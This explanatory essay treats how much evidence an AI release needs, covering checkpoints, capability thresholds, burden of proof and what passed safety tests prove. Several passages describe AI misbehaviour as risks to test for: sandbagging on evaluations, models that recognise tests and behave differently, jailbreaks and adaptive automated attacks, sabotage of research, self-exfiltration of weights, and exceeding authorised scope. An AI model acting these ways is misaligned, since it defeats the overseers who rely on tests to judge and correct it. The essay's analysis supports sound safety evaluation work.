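# How much evidence should the release of an AI model require, and can tests of earlier versions supply it?

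## What is decided when a model is released, and what counts as evidence?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Before a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new model to its customers, someone there has to decide that it is safe enough. The main concern is severe harm. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into protected computer networks, or it might take harmful actions that nobody asked for while working on its own.

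The developer also decides who gets the model and under what restrictions. Anthropic released a single set of weights on 1 September 2026 under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the models. (A system card is the public document in which a developer reports a model's tests, safeguards and remaining risks.) Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations may use it directly. Developers can also widen access in steps. GPT-5.6 reached the public in July 2026 after a preview for selected partners, which the US government had requested to allow time for capability assessments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to give the advanced cybersecurity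 functions of the company's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to a group of testers first.

Developers sometimes decide not to release a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, and released a successor nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

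### From training to launch

Training has two main parts, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text using an enormous collection that includes web pages, private datasets and text from other models. Post-training turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions, and developers usually teach the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to make its models reason at length before they answer, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

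During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints or, by Anthropic, "snapshots". Two checkpoints from the same training run may differ in both skill and behaviour, and developers test several of them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes a passage describing how Anthropic searched 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. The transcripts came from four sources, two of them partly trained checkpoints. The release candidate is the checkpoint that the developer intends to launch unless a problem turns up. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company bases its final judgement on both the release candidate's capabilities and the trend across earlier checkpoints.

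Some of the most laborious tests finish before the final weights exist. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence work through weapons scenarios with the model. In a separate exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent specialists graded the plans. The participants generally used an earlier checkpoint, which Anthropic calls representative of the final one. Part of the reason is probably that recruiting, scheduling and grading take time, so a developer that waited for the final weights would have to delay the launch. If it then retrained the model to fix a fault the experts had found, it would again have an untested version. Automated tests are easier to repeat, and Anthropic ran those for novel biological weapons on the final version.

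Outside testers work to the same timetable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released, as thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

A second reason to test early is internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff, which commonly starts before the public launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) explains why a test just before launch comes too late for some risks. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist. An employee can misuse the model in secret, and a model that runs as an agent inside the company could sabotage research or copy its own weights elsewhere. METR asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest. OpenAI now does something close to this. A version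 of Astra must pass alignment tests, which examine whether it respects the limits set for it, before staff may use it. OpenAI then restricts its use for a period before more employees get it as a coding agent. The drawback of testing early is that training may continue afterwards, in which case the results describe a version that the public never receives.

Before launch, the developer also adds safeguards around the weights. The most common are classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, and rules about who may do what. Models can also change after launch, so one product name can refer to more than one set of weights. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card for an update to two other models in the GPT-6 family. OpenAI also warns in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later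 versions than the ones it first launched.

### The model and the system around it

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Dots were a new product on an existing model, and a test of one is not automatically a test of the other. The model is the weights, while the system also includes whatever the developer puts around them: a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's text), filters, monitoring, and tools such as web search.

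Test scores in the same document can describe either a model alone or a model with some of its safeguards. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on Astra without the system-level safeguards, to check the behaviour of the weights themselves. Its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, also left out the production safeguards, and the company notes that these tests measure only one layer of protection. Its tests for users under 18 kept the protections for minors in place.

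A deployed system can be safer or more dangerous than the model it runs on. Filters make the system safer, so a test of the model alone will tend to overstate how much harm a user could do with the system. Tools such as a search engine or a command line have the opposite effect, because they let the model do things it could not do alone. The system prompt also matters. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A customer who builds a product on that interface without writing such instructions cannot rely on the better result.

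### Helpful-only versions

A model that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it. Developers therefore test a helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, to find out what the model can do.

What a model is able to do matters even if it refuses to do it, because refusals can fail. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain that this can happen when a user finds a jailbreak, a customer retrains the model through a service the developer offers, or someone steals the weights. They want companies to publish results from tests run both before and after safeguards are added, since either set alone is misleading. If the helpful-only version is dangerous and the finished model refuses reliably, access through a monitored service may be acceptable,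 but publishing the weights is not, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. If the helpful-only version is harmless, weak refusals matter less for this release, though they are a bad sign for the next, more capable model.

Getting such a version can take extra work. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. No earlier checkpoint without refusals then exists, so the developer has to build a version for the test. That version has different weights from the release candidate and its own quirks. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks, which Anthropic judged too few to affect its conclusions. Expert reviewers also found it presenting guesses as yield and dose figures. Anthropic saw some of these faults in Mythos 5.1 itself but thinks they may be more pronounced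 in the helpful-only version. Poor technical calibration is one of Anthropic's reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a top weapons specialist, and some of that weakness may come from the test version rather than the model being released.

The phrase "without safeguards" can also mean different things in a system card. Anthropic uses it in one card for both the helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1, which lacks Fable's extra blocks but still refuses enough requests that several tests needed the helpful-only version instead. Bowen and colleagues found a similar problem at Meta, whose tests "without guardrails" used models that still refused requests.

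### Capability thresholds

How much safeguarding a model needs depends on what it can do, and most large developers have written this into company policy. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own framework requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published such frameworks by December 2025, nine of which set thresholds. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High", which requires adequate safeguards before the model is deployed, and "Critical", which requires them during development as well. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at Critical for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor, released in November 2026, was the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI deployed externally, according to the company's findings as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2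 Astra and Sol*.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

Companies define these thresholds in words, and test scores are only indirect evidence of whether a model has crossed them. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. But in a test of designing DNA fragments that evade DNA suppliers' screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that this test predicts real-world success at all. The company concluded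 from these mixed results that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold and chose to treat it as though it had.

Such judgements appear in a system card. A typical one, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers internal deployment, an assessment against each threshold, safeguards, and threat models, which are accounts of how harm could come about. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report covering all its models, and each new system card explains how the new model changes that overall assessment. The developer writes these documents, and Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself.

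### Three kinds of safety claim

When a developer says that a release is safe enough, it relies on some mixture of three claims.

An inability claim is a claim that the model cannot do the harm. One example is Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. Part of the evidence comes from a panel of experts who rated the model's help from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert gave a 4. If an inability claim is true, it still holds when the model is jailbroken or stolen, because neither can draw out an ability the model lacks.

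A safeguard claim is that protections stop users from getting harmful help from a model that has, or may have, the ability to give it. Developers have to switch to this claim once a model crosses a threshold. The evidence for it comes from attacking the model. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker holds a conversation with Astra and changes tactics as it goes. The attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is demanding, because if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would pass a test of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Even a perfect score would cover only the attacks that someone tried, which is why Bowen and colleagues treat such tests as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

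A disposition claim is a claim that the model, whatever its abilities, will not do the harm of its own accord. It matters most for models that act with little supervision, including inside the company, because they could cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the launch, the company expanded the card's caveats to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Such tests are also limited by evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

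Anthropic's case for Mythos 5.1 used all three claims, and its evidence came from more than one set of weights. This leaves open how strong the evidence for any release must be before a developer may act on it, and whether it must come from the exact version being released.

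## How much proof should a release require, and who must supply it?

A developer can err by releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous, or by holding back one that would have been useful and harmless. How sure the developer should be that a model is safe before releasing it depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Let q be the probability that the model is safe enough, B the benefit of releasing a safe model, and H the harm of releasing an unsafe one. Count holding the model back as zero. Releasing it is then worth qB − (1 − q)H on average, which is above zero when

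q > H / (H + B)

If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the developer should release only when q is above 0.99. If it would be 999 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.999. A developer that is 95% sure falls short in both cases. With H = 99B, releasing at q = 0.95 gives an average loss of 4B (0.95B − 4.95B), and with H = 999B the average loss is 49B. At q = 0.95, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only if the harm would be less than 19 times the benefit.

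H is an average over everything an unsafe model might do, including no damage. If one unsafe model in a hundred would cause a catastrophe that does 9,900B of damage, and the rest would do none, H is 99B.

The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can measure H and B well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) examined how aviation, nuclear power and other industries set limits on risk. It found that setting a limit requires hard value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of reducing a risk should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of this.

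The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose society faces H = 99B, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm and collect the whole benefit. The developer's own threshold is then about 0.91, so at q = 0.95 it would gain on average from a release that leaves society worse off. In practice, developers don't collect the whole benefit either, which raises their threshold, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

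If a rival will release something similar anyway, as developers often argue, a release does less extra harm but also brings less extra benefit. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two, so a rival's release justifies a lower standard only if it reduces the extra harm by a larger proportion than the extra benefit.

### Waiting to test more

Developers can usually also wait and run another test. Suppose a further test catches 90% of unsafe models and passes every safe one. Running it means a loss of 0.1B, roughly the loss from a five-week delay for a model that is useful for a year.

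If q = 0.95 and H = 99B, passing the test raises q to about 0.995, which is enough to release the model. Testing the model and releasing it only if it passes is worth about 0.36B on average, compared with zero for shelving it and a loss of 4B for releasing it now. If H is 999B, a pass still raises q only to about 0.995, below the threshold of 0.999, so the developer would hold the model back whatever the result. Only a test that missed fewer than about 2% of unsafe models could change that decision.

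Testing can also be worthwhile when q is above the threshold. At q = 0.995 and H = 99B, releasing immediately is worth 0.5B, but testing first is worth about 0.85B. With this test available, immediate release is the best choice only when q is above roughly 0.999. H/(H + B) is therefore the value of q above which release is better than shelving the model for good, but the threshold for releasing it today is higher while an easy and informative test remains to be run.

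As *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, there is value in keeping other options open until more is known. A calculation that treats the decision as a one-off omits this value. The point applies most strongly to publishing a model's weights, which nobody can take back. A company can withdraw access to a model on its own servers, though it can't undo any damage already done.

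A limited release is a middle course between full release and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models businesses deciding whether to adopt AI. It concerns profit rather than safety, but the decision has the same structure. In the model, greater uncertainty does not change the average value of committing now, but it can raise the value of waiting and of a pilot with limited losses. The preview of GPT-5.6 for selected partners was such a pilot. How much a developer can learn from a preview depends on who takes part, and it would probably learn little from vetted companies about what criminals would do with the model.

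### Standards from law and engineering

Courts also act on uncertain evidence, and their standards vary with the stakes. In most American civil cases, the claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not ("preponderance of the evidence"). In the formula, this means q above 0.5, which fits disputes where the two possible errors are about equally bad. Some more serious civil matters, such as confining a person to a psychiatric hospital, require "clear and convincing" evidence. Courts avoid giving these standards numbers, but lawyers often put this one at about 0.75, which fits cases where wrongly accepting a claim is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

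Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which people usually translate as a probability of at least 0.9. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That ratio gives a threshold of about 0.91. A release whose potential harm is 99 times its benefit needs a threshold of 0.99, so even the criminal standard, as usually translated, is too weak for it.

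Unlike a court, which must decide on the evidence before it, a developer can gather more. The British safety engineering rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) therefore fits better. It requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. At q = 0.995 and H = 99B, the extra test described above would cut the expected harm from about 0.5B to 0.05B at a cost of 0.1B. ALARP would require that test, even though q had already passed 0.99.

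ALARP also has a gap. A developer stuck at q = 0.9 with no affordable way to improve has done everything practicable, but the model may still be far too dangerous. British regulators therefore combine the rule with a ceiling above which a risk is intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce. A sensible standard for AI releases would probably need both the rule and the ceiling.

### Burdens of production and persuasion

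Lawyers split the burden of proof in two. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the decision-maker is unconvinced at the end. The same party can carry both burdens, or different parties can carry each.

The table shows how different rules would treat a model for which all the evidence leaves q at 0.95.

| Rule | Who must persuade | Result at q = 0.95 |
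|---|---|---|
| Release if the model is more likely safe than not | Developer | Release |
| Release if the evidence of safety is clear and convincing (about 0.75) | Developer | Release |
| Release only if q is above 0.99 | Developer | Hold |
| Block only if the model is more likely unsafe than safe | Regulator | Release |
| Block only if the model is unsafe with probability above 0.99 | Regulator | Release |
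| Block if there is more than a 1% chance that the model is unsafe | Regulator | Hold |

Putting the burden of proof on the developer achieves little if the standard is low, and a regulator that bears the burden can still block a model if it has to show only a small chance of danger. Who bears the burden matters most when the standard is high. If either side would need 0.99 to win, the side without the burden wins for every model with q between 0.01 and 0.99. Under a preponderance standard, the burden decides the outcome only when q is exactly 0.5.

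In practice q isn't fixed in advance, because it depends on what people test, and the developer holds most of the means of testing: the weights, the checkpoints, the training records and the logs of internal use. Suppose q is 0.95 and the same test is available. If the model can be released unless a regulator proves it dangerous, a developer that cares only about launching has no reason to run the test, since it would give up 0.1B for a 4.5% chance of finding a reason not to launch. If the model can't be released until the developer shows that q is above 0.99, the same test offers a 95.5% chance of permission to release. Only the second rule makes testing the way to get a model released, though fear of lawsuits, concern for reputation and conscience may lead a developer to test under either rule.

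If developers bear the burden of proof, they face a different temptation, to choose tests the model is likely to pass and report only those. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) addresses part of this problem by proposing that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, set evidence standards for published safety claims, including claims that a set of evaluations was sufficient to support a release.

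A law can also give the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion to different parties. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October 2026. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically test a company and its frontier models. The company could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators would therefore produce the evidence, but the government would have to show that a model met this threshold. The draft would probably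 allow the release of a model with a 5% chance of being unsafe, since it would be hard to call such a risk imminent.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

The idea that developers should have to prove safety predates the current generation of models. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) held that developers must prove their technology is safe, at deployment and for as long as it operates, and that safety researchers need not show it is dangerous. *Taking control* (2023) complained that company frameworks built on tests for dangerous capabilities reverse this burden of proof, because they let development continue until a test finds a danger.

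*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the alternative. It uses the term to mean a positive case that a company's activities keep risks below acceptable levels, rather than just a lack of clear evidence of danger. Regulators would choose the categories of risk and set the limits, and developers would have to show that they stay within those limits. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, its internal workings and how it was trained, as well as the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

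Their main argument is that other dangerous industries already work this way. The designer of an American nuclear reactor has to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had shown unexpected damage on earlier flights. Those flights had ended safely, but nobody fully understood the fault, so in Feynman's view their success didn't guarantee that the next flight would be safe. A developer that has released several models without a disaster is in a similar position if it can't explain why nothing went wrong.

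As an illustration, Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for major disasters from AI-enabled biological weapons, for serious cyberattacks and for loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These limits apply to the chance of disaster, which differs from the chance that a model is unsafe. If one unsafe model in a hundred would lead to a biological disaster, a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires q to be at least 0.999. The table of limits also gives no time period. If a company releases a model every few weeks, a limit for each release would allow much more total risk than the same limit for each year.

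In autumn 2026 several prominent people proposed rules of this kind. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared AI to medicine on a podcast on 6 October. He said that a drug company must spend around a billion dollars to convince the US Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug, and that AI should face at least that. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Libnanews reported that he went further in an interview published on 3 November, calling for an international authority modelled on drug control. Companies would have to give it evidence comparing a model's expected benefits with its possible damage before they could sell the model, so Hinton's authority would need both B and H.

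The comparison with drugs is imperfect, as Libnanews also notes, because a regulator approves a drug for particular uses, while people use a general model for almost anything and can connect it to new tools later. Approval of a model would therefore have to state the uses and conditions that the evidence covered.

On 30 November OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive published proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would have developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. Developers would therefore have to supply the evidence before building a more powerful system, not only before selling it. According to Anews, the first threshold would concern whether the developer can reliably monitor what a model does. The proposal doesn't specify how convincing the demonstration must be, so it doesn't settle the case of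 a developer at q = 0.95. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that it also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The perplexity figures it has published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

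Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes law rather than shared industry standards. He would require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes two powers to stop a model, which place the burden of proof differently. Under the first, the authorities could block a release, or internal training and use, if testing showed an unacceptable risk to society. They would presumably have to establish that risk. Under the second, they could block a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety standards, so the developer would lose if the evidence was incomplete. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for damage caused by their own carelessness even when they have followed the rules, which would give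 them a reason to test beyond the minimum.

Some critics think no evidence from a developer should be enough to permit a release. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Another critic, thezvi, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a developer could meet every procedural requirement and q would still be low.

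### Objections and replies

A threshold of 0.99 or 0.999 doesn't require certainty. Reactor designers, for example, argue for low probabilities of failure without claiming that failure is impossible. The most common objection, that nobody can prove a negative, therefore applies only to a demand for complete proof. No amount of testing shows that a model will never do harm, and even *AI Risk Skepticism* accepts that complete proof is unlikely in some domains.

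That reply works only if developers can gather evidence that strong. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, and Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that attempts to read a model's internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. A duty to prove safety might therefore amount to a ban on the most dangerous models. Supporters of the duty can answer that the difficulty of proving safety doesn't make H smaller. If H is 999B and q can't exceed 0.99, the model should not be released. I think this answer is correct, but it depends heavily on the estimate of H.

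Delaying a useful model also does harm, because the problems it could solve remain unsolved in the meantime, and those losses are harder to see than a disaster. A regulator who expects blame for approving a dangerous model, but not for holding back a good one, will tend to require too much evidence, just as a developer that escapes most of the harm will tend to require too little. The calculation can account for delay through B and the cost of each test, but only if the people supplying those numbers estimate them honestly.

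One drawback of delaying a release is that rivals can get ahead, which a common rule helps prevent. OpenAI cited what it had lost by pausing training and testing in September as a reason for shared standards. Foreign rivals are a harder problem. American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei's essay as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so a long delay that bound only American companies could use up much of that lead.

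In the same article, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that rules for frontier laboratories favour those that can already afford large legal teams, and that Amodei has given no thought to who would oversee the regulators. A large developer could pay Hinton's billion dollars, for example, but a new one probably couldn't. Supporters reply that the duty would fall only on developers of the most capable models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that it could reduce the burden on smaller companies that build products on those models. This doesn't help a newcomer trying to build its own frontier model. Public funding for the tests might help, because the developer wouldn't have to pay for all the evidence, though it would still have to persuade the regulator.

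Finally, early rules may lock in a bad method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it an open question whether safety cases, the structured arguments that many proposals rely on, suit a technology that changes this fast. The economists' point about irreversible choices also applies to legislation, because laws are hard to repeal. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider approval regulation seriously, but it partly accepts this concern and lists preparatory work that should come before they apply such regulation to frontier models. Rules can also be easy to revise, however. OpenAI wants its limits to change as safeguards improve, and Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a new model may help build its successor.

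### What "cannot rule out" implies

Several decisions by developers show where they put the burden of proof in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring them, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Under this wording, the burden of proof is on the claim that the model is not dangerous, and "clearly" suggests a fairly high standard, though Anthropic gave no number. Anthropic did rule out the need for its next, stricter level of protection, so a model could pass the test.

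In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This shows that OpenAI does not wait for proof of danger, but not how much evidence is enough, since a developer could truthfully say the same whether the chance of danger was 2% or 80%.

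OpenAI combined the two formulas for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability in cybersecurity but could not rule it out, so it applied the corresponding safeguards. Read literally, "cannot rule out" would cover almost any model, because no test excludes a danger completely. OpenAI must have had some level of doubt below which it would have treated the danger as ruled out, but it did not publish that level.

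A low bar of evidence makes sense for adding safeguards, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones. Suppose that releasing a dangerously capable model without safeguards would do harm of 99B, and that safeguards would prevent 90% of that harm but reduce the model's usefulness by 0.05B. They are worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1 in 1,800. A developer that waited until the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would add them far too late.

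The label had heavier consequences for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, a level that requires safeguards even during development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it said the model had reached that level, and two days later it began the release. In Astra's case, "cannot rule out" was a provisional finding that triggered precautions while the company kept investigating.

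A developer that treats a model as dangerous as a precaution may also see little reason to find out whether it is. But the answer would help the developer judge how strong the safeguards need to be and what to expect of the next model.

In all four cases the developer was cautious in judging whether the model might be dangerous, and then released it. The releases therefore relied on the claim that the safeguards would work, and the "cannot rule out" standard does not specify how well a developer must prove that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on this point. The framework lists evidence the company might use, such as attacks by expert testers and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, but does not commit the company to any of it. An internal advisory group judges at the time whether the safeguards are sufficient.

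## What can a passed safety test prove?

A passed safety test makes it more likely that a model is safe. How much more likely depends on how often an unsafe model would pass the same test.

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 10% chance that its model is unsafe. Safe models pass the test 95% of the time, and unsafe models pass it 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 900 would be safe, and 855 of those would pass. The other 100 would be unsafe, and 20 of those would pass. Unsafe models would therefore account for 20 of the 875 passes, or about 2.3%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

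P(unsafe | pass) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

The pass has raised q, the probability that the model is safe enough, from 0.9 to about 0.977. This is still below the 0.99 that a release requires when the possible harm is 99 times the benefit.

Now suppose that unsafe models often recognise the test and behave well during it, so 80% of them pass. Unsafe models then account for 80 of 935 passes, or about 8.6%. The developer sees the same result as before but learns almost nothing from it.

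| Share of unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model which passed is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 95% | 10% |

Passing this test raises q from 0.9 to 0.99 only if no more than about one in twelve unsafe models would pass it. For q to reach 0.999 instead, no more than about one in 120 unsafe models could pass.

A second test helps if it catches unsafe models that the first one misses. If two independent tests each miss 20% of unsafe models, passing both would reduce the chance that a model is unsafe to about 0.5%. Passing the second test adds no evidence of safety if it misses the same unsafe models as the first.

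Developers seldom know what share of unsafe models would pass a safety test. They could estimate it by deliberately training some models to misbehave and counting how many pass, but faults introduced this way may be easier to find than ones that arose by accident.

### Tests without a single failure

Many safety tests consist of separate trials, such as harmful requests or simulated tasks, and the best possible result is no failures at all. If the model fails in a fraction p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at the usual 95% confidence level:

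(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million such trials. With a simulation as large as OpenAI's 54,000 internal coding tasks, we could at best show that the rate is below about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, an agent doing a million tasks a day would fail more than 50 times a day.

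Aircraft software engineers encountered this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered systems that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. They also showed that combining several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem. If two versions each fail once in a thousand cases, the pair fails together once in a million only if their failures are independent, and establishing independence requires about as much testing as measuring the pair's failure rate directly. The same difficulty applies to an AI developer that relies on a model's refusals and a separate filter, because a jailbreak that disguises a request well enough to get past the model may get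 past the filter too.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if a system has run for some period without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about a one-half chance of getting through another period of the same length. A simple version of the calculation assumes that every failure rate is equally likely beforehand. The chance that n trials without a failure will be followed by n more is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or 50.1% for 300 trials. A claim of much higher reliability needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

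### Test prompts and real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and randomly sampled from the situations in which the model will be used. Safety tests rarely satisfy either condition. Testers often produce prompts by varying a few templates, so 300 prompts may provide much less information than 300 independent ones. Testers also write the prompts before launch, when nobody knows everything users will ask for.

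People who want to misuse a model look for prompts that work, and someone who finds one can share it with thousands of others. A failure rate of one in a million random prompts would therefore be little reassurance if an attacker could find one of the failing prompts in an afternoon. Tests can also overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because testers tend to choose difficult cases.

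Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators find it very difficult to get results that are informative outside the test's specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less certain as testing moves from a model to a system and then to several agents working together.

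Anthropic made recommendations about several of these problems in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026). The post begins by admitting that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on tests that someone built. It adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and asks developers to define the behaviour they want to measure before they start.

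A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail the people who need to be directed to help. Anthropic therefore recommends counting both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. It also wants specialists, such as psychologists and biologists, to help decide what a good answer looks like.

A test made of single questions can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The user's questions look harmless individually but together amount to preparing a romance scam. Anthropic tests for this by having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model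 fails if any of its answers is inappropriate.

The grader, which is often an AI model too, is another source of error. Anthropic warns that such graders may favour long answers, or rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even when it also contains the harmful information. If a grader misses 30% of harmful answers and reports no failures in 300 trials, the bound on the true failure rate is about 1.4% rather than 1%. Anthropic recommends checking graders against human experts, which would let developers estimate the miss rate and make this correction.

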